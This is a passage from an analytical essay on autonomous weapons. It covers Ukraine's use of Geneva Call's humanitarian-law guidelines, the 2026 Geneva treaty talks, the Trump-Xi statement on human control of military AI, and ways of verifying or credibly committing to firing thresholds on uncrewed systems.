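Ukraine's armed forces have more detailed advice. Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*, a text from a Swiss humanitarian organisation, applies to uncrewed systems of all kinds and has a chapter on autonomous ones. Its authors recommend it to operators and commanders for study and use. Among its provisions:

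- If there is doubt whether a target is military, the attacker must suspend the attack until someone has verified it.
- Humans must keep meaningful control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack.
- Autonomous systems must stay out of densely populated areas, except in cases of imperative military necessity, such as defence against attacks.
- A system that loses its link should go home, shut down or neutralise itself.

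An opponent could exploit each of these restraints. Russia can create doubt by moving supplies in civilian vans. It can also jam a drone's link, and if the drone then flies home, the jamming has stopped the attack. Ukrainian designers developed terminal guidance to prevent this, so the advice on lost links is probably the hardest for soldiers to follow.

The exception for defence could matter most to civilians. The guidelines do not specify whether "defence against attacks" covers an attack on the machine alone. If it does, a robot could fire to protect itself on a crowded street, though it would still have to distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid excessive harm. A sentence limiting the exception to the defence of people would rule that out, and it would cost Ukraine little because most of its machines are cheap.

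The guidelines also recommend logging every mission, including the reasons for choosing each target. Investigators can use the log afterwards to find out what the software had registered, although it cannot stop a bad shot. The log is useful whether or not the opponent knows about it.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind rivals at the same time, so neither side would have to fear being the only one to hold back. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced the 1996 rules on mines. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

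The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such an agreement. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

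*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. By Friday the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight this became a protocol, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the prohibitions were gone, and states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

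Nobody has settled whether that instrument will be binding. Løvold, who plainly sides with the treaty's supporters, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In his account of the last night, he writes much more about Russia than about the United States. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

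The 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere without the countries that objected, which would at least give their own armies a common rule. But a ban on autonomous weapons that didn't include Russia would face from the start the same problem that led five members to leave the Ottawa landmine treaty.

Even a successful negotiation might not have changed the restraint margin, because none of the wording Løvold reports concerned what a machine may do to protect itself. States could agree on human control over targeting and still disagree about whether a sentry robot may shoot someone stealing it.

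### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November, the day before the Geneva conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The agreement between the US and China on human control of military AI appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026). China's account contained the broader promise to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement as covering "major" military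 decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

Major decisions are a much smaller category than all decisions. They include a nuclear launch but probably not a shot at one car. The word "involved" is just as vague, because it covers both a person who approves a target every 45 seconds and an engineer who set a robot's threshold a year earlier and has since changed jobs.

The announcement still has some value. In his interview, Scharre regretted that neither China nor Russia had said publicly that humans would always control the launch of nuclear weapons, which he considered a very low bar. A spoken promise from the two presidents is more than existed then. But it doesn't help a naval officer in the South China Sea predict what an uncrewed boat will do when he approaches it.

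### A setting that rivals cannot see

Inspectors can count missiles but cannot see a firing threshold, which the weapon's owner can change overnight. The level of autonomy can be equally hard to see. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could already run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

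Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz. In October 1962 President Kennedy sent the navy to stop Soviet ships from carrying more weapons to Cuba. Suppose he had sent robotic ships programmed to fire on any vessel that crossed the blockade line. He could have told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the decision was out of his hands, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. But Khrushchev could not have seen the ships' software, and he might well have suspected that Kennedy had kept a way to call them off.

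A promise not to fire first is also hard to verify. If Kennedy had promised that his robotic ships would never fire first, Khrushchev would have had no evidence beyond the promise itself.

Rivals can learn about each other's machines by watching how they behave, but only slowly. At the checkpoint, a robot with a threshold of 0.67 and one with 0.95 act differently only when a car sets off two alarms in a row, which happens with about 19 in every 1,000 cars. The observer would also have to know what the sensor had registered. A software update could then make a month of observations useless overnight.

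Cryptography offers a partial solution. The owner could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the robot's program, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered a single character of the program. The fingerprint would not reveal the threshold. After a disputed shooting, inspectors could check the fingerprint against the program on the robot to see whether the owner had changed the software. The check would not show whether the original setting was cautious, and it would work only if the owner handed over the right robot. An army that updates its drones every week would also have to deposit a new fingerprint each time.

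*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a much larger version of the problem, namely how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible if the adversary believes that the state will keep it. One way to make a commitment credible is "tying hands", which means making it more damaging for the state to break the commitment later, for instance by promising in public.

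The penalty for cheating has to exceed what even an aggressive government would gain from it. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary embarrassment is enough when the gain could be lasting dominance over every rival. The gain from secretly lowering a sentry robot's threshold is far smaller. Against disguised attackers, lowering it saved the owner of the cheap robots only 12.5 per 1,000 cars on the scale used earlier. But a cheat is penalized only if someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 125, which is more than the example's value for a human life.

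Governments also change their minds. Adversaries may believe that today's leaders are restrained but doubt that the next ones will be, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. For example, one American administration adopted a civilian-protection programme in 2022, and the next cut most of the programme's staff. A rival who had trusted an American promise about firing thresholds in 2022 would have had reason to reconsider it three years later.

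One proposed alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the feared behaviour difficult or impossible. For an uncrewed boat, this could mean leaving off the gun. Anyone with binoculars can check for a gun, and fitting one takes longer than changing a numerical setting. An unarmed boat cannot shoot a fisherman, but it also cannot shoot a thief, so its owner must be ready to lose it or send someone to rescue it. The guarantee therefore suits cheap scouts and survey craft much better than sentries. It also lasts only until the owner decides to add weapons, as Ukraine did when it put missiles on its Magura boats.

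### Fixed rules and secrecy

The defence researcher Michael Haas has warned that opponents will manipulate any fixed rule, as the Taliban did with ISAF's rule against shooting unarmed men. Software could make this easier, because every robot running the same program makes the same mistake until someone changes the program, while soldiers who have seen a trick twice begin to expect it.

An army can confuse attackers without changing the firing threshold by varying where the robot stands, which sensor it uses for the second look, or whether a patrol is waiting around the corner. This endangers other people less than having the robot choose at random whether to take a third look. Random choice would keep an attacker from knowing how long he had, but some harmless drivers would die because the robot happened to wait less time.

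Another response is to keep the rule secret. Secrecy may deter, as when aircrews are wary of every Shahed because a few are armed. The Pentagon is used to secrecy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson would not comment on how the directive's review applied to any particular weapon. But a secret rule cannot reassure a rival or help a driver work out where to stop.

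How much openness costs depends on what the army publishes.

| What the army publishes | Who can use it | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Where to stop and what the warnings mean | Harmless drivers and sailors | How close he can get before the robot reacts |
| That a lone robot will not kill to save itself | Anyone who approaches by mistake | That he can attack it without being shot by it |
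| The firing threshold | Lawyers and rival governments | Little, unless he also knows how the sensors judge him |
| The signs that the sensors look for | Independent testers | How to look harmless |

The sensor's workings are the most dangerous detail to reveal, because attackers who knew them could disguise themselves, and most would then get past the cheap robot. They would learn much less from the threshold alone. An army could therefore publish the threshold and the warnings, and show the sensor's workings only to testers it trusts. ISAF made a similar compromise when it released only the main provisions of its directives.

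Publishing a ban on killing to save a machine also tells thieves that they won't be killed for taking it. This matters least when the machine is cheap enough to lose and carries nothing secret. The owner of a $130 million surveillance drone would probably prefer to leave opponents unsure whether it would kill to protect the drone, even if the drone carried no weapons.

Scharre suggests that states could borrow from the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. A version for uncrewed boats could set the distance at which a boat must sound a warning and the signal a ship's captain gives to show that he is turning away. Neither navy would have to reveal its software, because a sailor on a nearby deck could hear whether the boat sounded its warning.
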